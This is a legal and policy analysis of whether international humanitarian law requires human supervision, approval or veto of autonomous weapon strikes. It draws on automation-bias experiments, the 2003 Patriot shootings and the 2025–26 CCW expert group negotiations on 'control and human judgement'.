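Even Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the rule on choice of weapon, in Article 57(2)(a)(ii), can prohibit the use of an autonomous one. The ICRC goes further, arguing that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon.

This matters most for weapons that act too fast for anyone to intervene. An army whose drone struck within two seconds has to explain why it used such a drone, and cannot simply answer that there was no time for a veto. It also has to explain its choice of weapon if an autonomous weapon makes it impossible to warn civilians, or if it had two autonomous weapons to choose from and an operator could quickly deactivate only one of them.

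The duty has limits, because feasibility includes military considerations. *Command Responsibility*, by the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller, describes a commander who could destroy tanks on a road with either autonomous weapons or Apache helicopters. The helicopters might endanger fewer civilians, but the commander needs them in the nearby towns, where their pilots can better tell enemy forces from residents. Sending the autonomous weapons to the road may then be lawful, provided the expected harm there is not excessive. The same choice would be hard to defend if the helicopters were idle and could attack the tanks without much risk.

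Jamming does not automatically excuse a commander either, because enemies often jam radio links and the commander can usually foresee losing contact. A link that fails one time in five still lets someone intervene the other four times. Miller suggests that commanders should be able to set in advance what a weapon does if it loses contact. The weapon may continue if the attack would be lawful without supervision, and otherwise it must stop attacking. If a weapon can neither resist jamming nor be set in this way, the commander should plan as though it had no supervisor from the start.

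American policy contains a similar safeguard. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), the Pentagon's directive calls for a weapon to stop or ask its operator for further input if it cannot complete an engagement as the operator intended. Policy does not prove what the law requires, but the directive suggests that such a safeguard is practicable and therefore harder to call unfeasible.

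Lawyers disagree about whether the duty also applies to designers. Some participants in the Stockholm workshop described by Bruun and colleagues thought that states must develop weapons that preserve the user's ability to cancel an attack. Others saw the lack of a fail-safe as just one characteristic a commander must consider when choosing a weapon. The second view fits the text better, because rules about attacks and military operations do not naturally cover design work done years before a war, although a weapons review under Article 36 might still reject the design. An army that never bought a weapon with a link may therefore escape the duty.

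### What missiles and mines prove

The main argument against a legal requirement that a person be able to stop every attack is state practice. Such a requirement would prohibit missiles that nobody can recall and mines that nobody watches, but states do not treat every use of these weapons as unlawful.

Missiles are good evidence that no such general rule exists, but they are weaker evidence about weapons that search for their targets, for the reasons given earlier. Jensen argues that every autonomous weapon should be able to cancel an attack and that weapons reviewers should test for that ability.

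Mines are a closer comparison, and states added specific rules for them to the general ones. In 1907 they allowed unanchored naval contact mines only if the mines became harmless within an hour after the user lost control of them. The amended mines protocol of 1996 requires armies to fence and monitor fields of ordinary anti-personnel mines. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must be built so that no more than 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. They must also have a backup deactivation feature, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

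These measures take the place of live control, and the table shows how they might apply to a weapon that searches for its target.

| Measure for mines | Equivalent for a searching weapon | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Fence and monitor the minefield | Close a road or sea area and watch its edges | Protect civilians who are already inside |
| Make the mine destroy itself after a set period | End the search after a set time | Prevent a wrong strike before the time runs out |
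| Make the mine harmless when its user loses control | Stop attacking when the radio link fails | Help if the weapon never had a link |

Borrowing from this model, the ICRC would accept self-destruction or self-neutralisation where supervision is not feasible, with a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched. So even an organisation that wants strict new rules does not treat live supervision as indispensable for every weapon.

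The comparison with minefields is limited because soldiers can fence a minefield but not 400 square kilometres of villages beneath a circling munition, although they may be able to close a military zone or a stretch of road. States also had to negotiate safeguards such as fencing, and an army cannot rely on the precedent without them.

In 1997 a large majority of states decided that fencing, monitoring and self-destruction did not protect civilians well enough from anti-personnel mines, and banned those mines. They did not ban anti-vehicle mines. Mine law is therefore reasonable support for leaving a weapon unsupervised when it attacks military vehicles or equipment in a closed area for a limited time. It is poor support for doing the same with weapons that target people, and not much support for doing so with weapons that attack lorries near a town, where civilian drivers could trigger a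 strike.

### Is supervision necessary?

No general rule requires someone to supervise every autonomous attack. Supervision becomes necessary when a person could learn that a strike would be unlawful and act on that information in time, without unreasonable military disadvantage. It may also be necessary if the expected harm would otherwise be excessive. In that case, the lack of a workable communications link to the weapon is a reason not to attack.

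In Miller's model, meaningful human control is the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. At a minimum, commanders must understand the weapon and explain its limits to their forces, restrict when and where it operates, and be able to investigate if it does something unexpected. Live supervision is an additional measure for when these are not enough.

Miller imagines an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks and selects wrong targets slightly more often than a person would. A commander can use it on stretches of road far from towns, at quiet times, with roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to towns, the commander may also have to program no-fire areas, such as hospitals and crowded districts. If the weapon still cannot reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the streets, a person has to supervise it or approve its targets.

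This is close to McFarland's view, since in both the need for intervention rises with the danger to civilians. But Miller's minimum could be too low if commanders treated it as a complete list, because the duty of constant care also forbids them to ignore a working video feed.

The comparison with command responsibility is also imperfect. Under that doctrine, commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures. A weapon cannot commit a crime or be deterred by punishment. Investigating a wrong strike may prevent later ones, but it does not protect the people already hit.

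Investigating accidents can still change what the law requires. Michael Meier, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army whom Miller interviewed, said that the first accident may not be a violation. If accidents keep happening and nobody does anything about them, the commander will struggle to call them unforeseeable. An army that began the war using a weapon without a supervisor might therefore have to add one after the first few accidents, or stop using the weapon.

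### Is supervision sufficient?

A supervisor's power to stop a strike does not make up for a judgement that the planners failed to make, because the duty to cancel an attack adds to the planners' duties rather than replacing them. Otherwise, a commander could release weapons over an unfamiliar town and leave the supervisor to find out who lived there.

One possible reply is that the supervisor could make the judgement during the operation. Suppose a drone finds a vehicle, circles it for ten minutes and sends back clear pictures. The supervisor studies them, considers who is nearby and decides to let the strike go ahead. A person has then judged that strike before it happens, and it would be odd to treat the judgement as worthless because the supervisor could only stop the strike, not order it. The ICRC would still object, because it thinks the attack began when the drone was activated.

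Even setting aside the ICRC's view of when an attack begins, this reply only partly works. By the time the drone is circling, someone has already chosen the weapon and the area and decided whether to warn civilians, and the supervisor may have had no say in those decisions. The reply also assumes that the supervisor really examined the target, which is much harder to establish when the supervisor can only veto an attack than when the supervisor must approve it.

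### Veto and approval

IHL does not mention human approval or a human veto, and the Protocol does not require a person to approve each strike. Approval leaves at least an identifiable moment when a person chose to attack. Under a veto, a supervisor who does not intervene may have judged the target lawful, been unsure, or been looking at another screen. The American Patriot air-defence system gives its operator a veto in automatic mode, launching at the targets it selects unless the operator aborts.

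Sharkey's objection about doubtful targets also favours approval, because an unsure supervisor can then respect the presumption of civilian status by doing nothing.

But approval does not guarantee judgement, as Roff and Moyes pointed out. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation that made the same point about an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes". The delegation wanted to show that judgement can also be built into automated systems, which is more debatable. A supervisor with a veto can just as reflexively leave it unused. Approval also doesn't end the duty to cancel an attack. If a missile takes two minutes to reach an approved target, and a bus stops there after one, the operator must divert the missile if that is feasible.

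Human approval is safer than a veto when the target's status is uncertain, but the law does not always require it. A veto can be lawful if someone has properly judged the attack beforehand and the supervisor only has to watch for exceptions.

### What the supervisor needs

To be legally useful, a supervisor needs information, time, authority and a stop command that works. The information has to bear on whether the attack is lawful. A camera that shows a lorry's shape but not its passengers may confirm that the software has found a lorry without helping anyone decide whether it is a lawful target. The supervisor should also know what the commander assumed. If the commander assumed that the road was closed, for example, the supervisor can then recognise a civilian car on it as a warning that the assumption may be wrong.

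The available time is shorter than it first appears. In the earlier example, six drones matched lorries in a convoy and struck 20 seconds later. Suppose that the picture takes two seconds to reach the supervisor, a stop command takes three seconds to reach a drone, and a drone cannot break off during its last five seconds. That leaves ten seconds to look and decide, or less than two seconds for each lorry. If the drones waited two minutes before striking, there would be about 18 seconds for each, which might be enough to notice children in the back of a lorry but not to find out why they were there. (All these figures are invented, and how well people use such intervals is a separate question.)

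A supervisor should have the authority to stop a strike without asking anyone. The United States has explained that different people within a command may carry out different precautions, and that a commander who controls the necessary resources may decide whether a precaution is feasible. This arrangement makes sense for sending a reconnaissance aircraft, but it works badly for stopping a strike that is seconds away. Orders that allow a veto only for technical faults would also be inadequate, because a weapon can work perfectly and still be about to kill civilians.

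The stop command has to reach every weapon it is meant to stop, including any already on final approach. If it cannot reach a weapon, the commander must treat that weapon's strike as unstoppable when judging the attack.

### A ship's gun and a swarm of drones

In case A, supervision is necessary while the console works, because the operator can watch the radar picture and hold fire with little disadvantage. Approval for each shot is not necessary, because waiting for it could let a missile hit the ship. The captain's choice of a fast automatic gun is therefore defensible, though it might not be against a slow target.

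The veto is also useful here despite the gun's speed, because the operator can hold fire well before the gun has a chance to select an airliner. If the ship's main radar picks one up 60 kilometres away, approaching at 15 kilometres a minute, the operator has up to four minutes to act before it arrives. An attacker who realises that an aircraft is protected must break off the attack, even if the aircraft's crew failed to identify it. The operator therefore needs standing authority to stop the gun without calling the captain. The veto supports the captain's earlier judgement that the sky was likely to be clear, but it would not make it lawful to switch on the gun beneath a busy air route.

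In case C, supervision is clearly necessary because the drones have a radio link, they are near a town, and the supervisor might see something that makes a strike unlawful. But supervision is not sufficient, because the commander has not established which lorries are military and the supervisor has neither the time nor the information to do so.

Requiring the supervisor to approve each strike, rather than only allowing a veto, would help, since the drones would then leave a doubtful lorry alone. But if the pictures still did not show who was using the lorries, a careful supervisor would have to refuse most of the strikes. If the enemy jammed the link, the drones would have to stop attacking, because otherwise all thirty would strike lorries whose use nobody had checked.

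## Whether supervisors can stop a wrong strike in practice

A supervisor with enough time, a clear picture of the situation and a working stop command still has to notice that something is wrong and act on it. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, makes this less likely. People follow a machine's wrong advice, and they fail to act on a problem when the machine raises no alarm. The second error is especially dangerous when a strike goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes it.

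### Experiments on checking a machine's answer

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets classified pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet classified ten aircraft under time limits of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

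In the easier rounds, where cadets could check the answer for themselves, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials. Among 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who took the same test in 2022, the rate was 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often wrong advice misled people. When the AI was wrong, cadets gave up a correct answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials, and the public did so in an estimated 18.2 per cent.

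Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is harder to interpret. They analysed 516 cadet trials, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include cadets who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

The cadets took account of how well tested their adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in training. The public barely distinguished between the two. A good supervisor should behave as the cadets did, but the result does not prove that West Point's training caused this behaviour, because the cadets were also better at the task. They scored 77 per cent in practice, while the public scored 52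 per cent, little better than guessing. However, the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

The public sample came from a larger experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In the 2024 journal version, they found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little more were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the best informed. A short introductory course might therefore make supervisors more trusting without making them more careful. But the evidence about well-informed people is thin, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered the experiment's two factual questions about AI correctly.

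Laboratory results may exaggerate how often professionals defer to machines. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

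The experiments' results could be too optimistic for other reasons. About half of the advice in the West Point test was wrong, which gave the cadets good reason to be suspicious. A weapon that an army was willing to use would be wrong much less often. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Supervisors may therefore become less attentive as the software improves.

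The West Point test also could not measure failure to act, the error that matters most under a veto, because participants had to give an answer before they saw any advice. They faced no enemy decoys, had not spent hours waiting for something to happen, and could not kill anyone with a wrong answer. The experiments are good evidence that people defer to machines, and that how much they defer varies with knowledge and probably with training, but they do not provide an error rate for combat.

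### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system had the task of stopping ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It shot down two friendly aircraft, on 22 March and 2 April 2003. (Sharkey's guidelines for ICRAC wrongly date these shootings to 2004.)

A Patriot crew sees aircraft only as icons on a screen, which show the computers' conclusions, according to MIT Technology Review. On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic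 signal requesting identification, received no reply and launched a missile, which killed both men on board the Tornado.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry identified several other causes:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered models from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about.
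- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal, which all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was flying nearby.
- Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms.

The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An American investigation similarly found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

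A minute is much longer than the supervisor in case C would have for each lorry. But the icon was wrong, the identification check failed, and the crew had no other good source of information. More time would have helped the crew mainly because the data would have changed.

After this shooting, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by the US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who led the Army's later study of Patriot operators, describes how this precaution failed. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The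 interceptor searched for the missile, found an American F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

According to the official summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts disagree about whether the officer meant to fire, but in both, several people were supervising the system and none of them prevented the strike. The official version also shows why adding more supervisors may not help much if they all rely on similar data and on one another.

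### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but during the war Patriot engaged enemy missiles nine times, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The panel also blamed poor identification equipment and weak communications, and recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

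The Army's own board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for relying on rote drills instead of judgement. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the board's view that the system was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little preparation. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but operators' training did not include this information. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

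Some of the causes predate training. Ding (2024) uses the Patriot shootings as one of four case studies of how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. These flaws may make it very difficult for an operator to decide whether to stop a strike.

American Patriot units fired at eleven targets during the invasion, and two of them were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. Measured against coalition flights, the rate was about one in 20,500. The first figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an alert, because a crew relying on the second could badly underestimate the chance that a target they fired at was friendly.

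### Evidence in favour of supervision

Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. This is good evidence that fast, automated defence works with a crew in charge, but weaker evidence that the crew can stop a launch, because none of these launches needed to be stopped.

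Navies have used automatic guns supervised by an operator for decades. This suggests that supervision can work where targets are distinctive, few civilians are present and the crew turns on automatic mode only when it expects an attack. But there is little public evidence of shots that operators rightly prevented, so it is unclear how often their veto has saved an aircraft.

A case at sea shows how slowly a crew can react even after a clear warning. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one, whose two crew members ejected, and narrowly missing the other. The cruiser had misidentified the jet it hit as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's identification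 equipment and data link had been failing for weeks, while people on watch believed both were working. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

These accounts blame mistakes by people and do not suggest that the ship's weapons chose the targets themselves. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) attributes the incident partly to too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues who speak up when a decision looks wrong. The incident is a reason not to assume that a supervisor in case A would use a spare four minutes well, but it is not an argument for removing the supervisor.

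### Twenty-second approvals in Gaza

Approval can also become a formality, as one report from Gaza alleges. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, described an Israeli system of the same name that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The system advised intelligence officers and people authorised the bombing, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But one source said officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was male. The source also called the human role a "rubber stamp", in a passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024).

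According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the system's data is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions on targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. The main uncertainty is whether analysts vetted each name again before passing it to the people who handled the strike. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that decisions took seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

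If the 20-second account is accurate, the approvals were largely nominal. The magazine also reported an error rate of 10 per cent. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 names in an hour, about 18 of them wrong. Checking that the target was male would catch any women among those 18, but it would not show whether a man was a fighter, which was the legal question.

Automation bias may not be the best explanation for such approvals. According to Abraham's sources, the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. An officer who checked only the target's sex could have been following instructions. Kahn and colleagues make the general point that if an organisation's procedures have staff trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. Teaching individual officers about bias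 would not fix those procedures.

### How many strikes one person can check

Suppose the roads in case C are busier than in the earlier examples, and each of the thirty drones proposes a target every ten minutes. The supervisor then receives three proposals a minute, or 120 over the forty minutes. If a proper check takes a minute, the supervisor can check only 40 of them. The other 80 strikes go ahead unchecked if the supervisor only has a veto, but wait if each strike needs the supervisor's approval.

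If one proposal in ten is wrong, 12 will be wrong in total. A supervisor who checks 40 at random and never makes a mistake will catch four on average, so the drones will carry out eight wrong strikes under a veto. Under approval they will carry out none, but they will miss 72 lawful targets.

The supervisor could instead spend 20 seconds on every proposal. That would prevent more wrong strikes only if a short look caught more than a third of the errors that a full check would. A short look might catch that many if the errors were obvious, such as a tractor that the software had misidentified as a lorry, but probably not if the supervisor had to work out who was using the lorry.

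Using fewer drones reduces the backlog quickly, as the table shows.

| Drones | Proposals in 40 minutes | Proposals checked | Unchecked strikes under a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | None, if proposals are evenly spaced |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | None, if proposals are evenly spaced |

This supervisor could manage at most ten drones, even in theory, because each drone needs one minute of attention in every ten. Researchers call this limit "fan-out", which *FleetScape* (2026) describes as an estimate of how many drones one person can control. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) explains that the limit depends on how long the operator can leave each robot alone and how long it takes to deal with one.

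Real strike proposals would arrive at irregular intervals. If they arrived at random, two or more would come in about 26 per cent of minutes with ten drones, and in about 9 per cent with five. A commander who wanted every strike checked would therefore need to use considerably fewer than ten drones, or have the drones wait while the supervisor was busy.

*GURU* (2026) cites field studies by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised a much larger group of 100 robots of different kinds. These studies offer little support for case C because the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload, and because keeping 100 robots on their tasks is different from judging 100 possible strikes.

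Some experiments on drone supervision test an even narrower skill. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) has participants watch a seven-second clip of a moving swarm and report the colour of a drone that disappears. The paper does not present this task as a model of real drone failures. The task measures how well people keep track of many objects, so someone could do very well at it and still be unable to recognise an unlawful target.

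### Remedies and the evidence for them

The evidence on training is the most direct, but it is mixed. The West Point experiment is encouraging, though the experience of Patriot crews after 2003 is less so. The Army added incidents like the two shootings to its courses and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not made training substantially longer and still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar errors continued in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

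Hawley regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as, in effect, fully automatic. He doubts that even a well-trained crew can reliably watch for a rare failure. Drills that always follow the same pattern probably make this worse. The Defense Science Board wanted training to include "unbriefed surprises", which seems sensible because a supervisor's main job is to notice what the planners did not expect. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on case studies of cars, airliners and air defence, and recommends combining training with changes to design and procedures.

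Research on workload strongly supports giving each supervisor fewer drones, which leaves more time for each one. More time does not guarantee attention, however, and a person with almost nothing to do may miss the one alert that matters. The American general who asked for Hawley's study described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Inattention is a serious problem for an air-defence crew on duty for weeks, but probably a minor one in a forty-minute mission.

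Better displays could shorten each check. Cutting the time from a minute to 30 seconds would let the supervisor in case C check 80 of the 120 proposals instead of 40. *FleetScape* points out that operators often have to combine separate camera feeds, maps and instrument panels in their heads, which makes it hard to understand what the whole fleet is doing. Putting these in one display should help. But a display that presents the software's conclusion more clearly could also make a wrong conclusion more convincing, as the Patriot's icon did. Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs that make people verify the machine's answer independently. It also warns that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

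Software could do some of the checking too. *UAV-SwarmAgent*, a system for tasks such as assessing wildfires, assigns a separate AI agent to each drone to verify its findings. A similar arrangement in case C would reduce the supervisor's workload. But it would be much less useful if the second program tended to make the same mistakes as the first, and the supervisor could then defer to both.

The best evidence for a slower tempo is the Tornado inquiry's finding that the software would probably have corrected itself after a delay. The F/A-18 shooting shows that a pause has to be easy to understand. Keeping the launchers on standby was meant to give people time to think, but it failed because the order ending the pause also triggered the launch. A safer design would have required a separate command to fire.

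Slowing down can be dangerous when missiles are on their way. After the second shooting, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley thinks this effectively took them out of the war, because there is often too little time to ask before a ballistic missile arrives. He thinks it was lucky that no more missiles came. He also warns that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who intervene too much.

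The drones in case C, by contrast, can usually wait, because a military lorry on a road is rarely about to kill anyone within the next minute, though waiting will let some lorries escape. Before relying on the supervisor, the army could also run exercises in which a few civilian lorries appear among many military ones, without telling the supervisor when, and count how many of the wrong strikes the supervisor stops.

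## What states have agreed and what they still dispute

An army that sends out the drones in case C needs a competent supervisor only if the law or its own government requires one. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2013, when they asked for an informal meeting of experts, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They have since agreed on several statements about the human role but have put none into a treaty.

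Unlike a treaty, a report that government experts adopt by consensus is not legally binding by itself, but lawyers can cite it as evidence of what governments believe the law is.

### The 2019 statement and the December 2025 draft

In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed that human judgement is essential to ensure that any use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. The agreement carries weight because the group works by consensus and the United States, Russia and China all take part. But it is vague, because it refers to judgement rather than control and does not specify who must judge, when or how often. For example, a commander who sets a weapon's limits before launch and then loses contact with it has exercised human judgement, and so has a supervisor who studies each target for ten minutes.

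From 2024 the group had a mandate to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so delegates had to choose words without knowing whether they would end up in a treaty or a political declaration. In 2025 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked them whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people could sometimes exercise judgement and control earlier and less directly (reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

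The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) leaned towards the second answer in its draft of 18 December 2025. It stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The agreement was provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

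The phrase "is needed" is weaker than "it is prohibited" and "must", which the same draft uses elsewhere, including for the duty to hold individuals accountable. It still has some force, because a state that must comply with IHL, and accepts that it needs human judgement and control to do so, can hardly argue that it may do without them. The adjective "context-appropriate" leaves states more room, because a state can accept the sentence and still argue that the appropriate amount of control after launch is none.

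The draft then listed measures that states "should" take to secure this judgement and control. "Should" makes the measures recommendations, and "inter alia" means that the list is not exhaustive.

| What states "should" ensure | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations | When the human must do it, and for how many strikes at once |
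| Effects that users can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | How tight the limits must be |
| No significant change to the mission parameters without human intervention | Which changes are significant |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Whether anyone must be able to intervene |
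| Operation within a defined perimeter and only against military objects | How large the perimeter may be |

Because the measure is worded with "and/or", a state can choose a built-in mechanism alone under the draft, without live supervision. "And" would have required every weapon to have both the mechanism and a way for someone to deactivate it in time. The anti-radar munition in case B has no data link, but it would satisfy this measure if it destroyed itself at the end of its two-hour search. That would not protect people beside a radar that the munition strikes after ninety minutes.

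Case B would also meet the other measures fairly easily, since 400 square kilometres is a defined perimeter and a military radar is a military object. The second measure is the serious obstacle, because the weapon's user may be unable to anticipate what a strike would do if the radar stopped in a village. The draft separately prohibited using a weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For case B, that prohibition is stricter than the sentence on human judgement and control.

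The draft puts the requirement of human judgement and control in part III, which contains the prohibitions and measures specific to autonomous weapons. Part II restates general IHL, such as the principle that the law imposes obligations on states and people, not on machines. Because the requirement is in part III rather than part II, a government can more easily treat it as a new measure that would bind only the states that later accept it, and not as a description of what the law already demands of every state. The placement doesn't prove that reading, because part III also includes rules that are plainly existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians.

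### How "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement"

The GGE held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Much of the argument was about paragraph 36 of the chair's draft, which contained the requirement for "human judgement and control". The chair proposed changing this phrase to "control and human judgement", which leaves it unclear whether the control must also be human.

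Israel welcomed the change for roughly that reason. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate argued that the old phrase led readers to assume that humans would keep control of a weapon while it operates. Israel thinks people can exercise judgement when they design the weapon, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide to activate the weapon. The United Kingdom also supported the new order, arguing that human control is only one of the controls an armed force needs. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

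The paragraph also allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". Canada said this could mean direct or indirect measures taken before or during an attack, with a human deciding which ones the circumstances call for. Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become remote or procedural. It also warned that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options.

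A proposal associated with Ireland would have gone further by requiring people to remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation. This is close to McFarland's test and would have counted heavily against case B. Singapore replied that the proposal seemed to impose constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The reply is convincing for the ship's gun in case A once a missile is close, but less convincing as an objection to the whole proposal. The gun's operator can still hold fire when an airliner appears on the radar several minutes away, and being able to intervene need not mean intervening constantly.

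The ICRC, whose own standard is among the strictest, agreed with Switzerland, Ireland, France and others that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. In its view, the law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Several of the governments most sympathetic to strict rules therefore accepted that an attack can sometimes comply with present law without a person watching it.

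### What the group adopted

On the day before adoption, the chair circulated a revised draft that dropped the paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Chile, Cuba and New Zealand regretted the deletion, and Chile also complained that the text no longer gave explainability the same weight as predictability, reliability and traceability. Norway called the compromise a "razor-thin landing zone". The deletion changed the paragraph numbers, and India placed the passages on the human role in paragraphs 34 to 36, according to the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting.

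The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September and kept the new word order. Presenting the result a week later, in den Bosch described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, a specification of how people exercise them, and related measures. In the presentation, which appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he also mentioned measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, which depend on users being able to understand the weapon's anticipated effects.

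States have accepted by consensus that human judgement must play some part in the lawful use of autonomous weapons, but not that a person must approve each strike, be able to veto it or watch the weapon.

Türkiye qualified its acceptance of the agreed text a few hours before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript. It read each "must" in the report as reflecting duties that a state already has, applying only as far as that state's own treaties do. It denied that accepting the wording meant recognising settled customary law, and it described the text as a technical reference. It also understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Türkiye spoke only for itself, but its statement shows that a government may join a consensus while believing it has conceded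 little.

Austria was unhappy for the opposite reason. It told the preparatory meeting that the outcome fell well below its expectations because a few delegations had secured deletions and some fundamental changes at the last minute. It still regarded the report as a solid basis for negotiations. The report recommended only that the coming Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

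### Which weapons the report covers

Any requirement of human judgement covers only the weapons that fall within its definition. Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target with fatal results without a human operator intervening.

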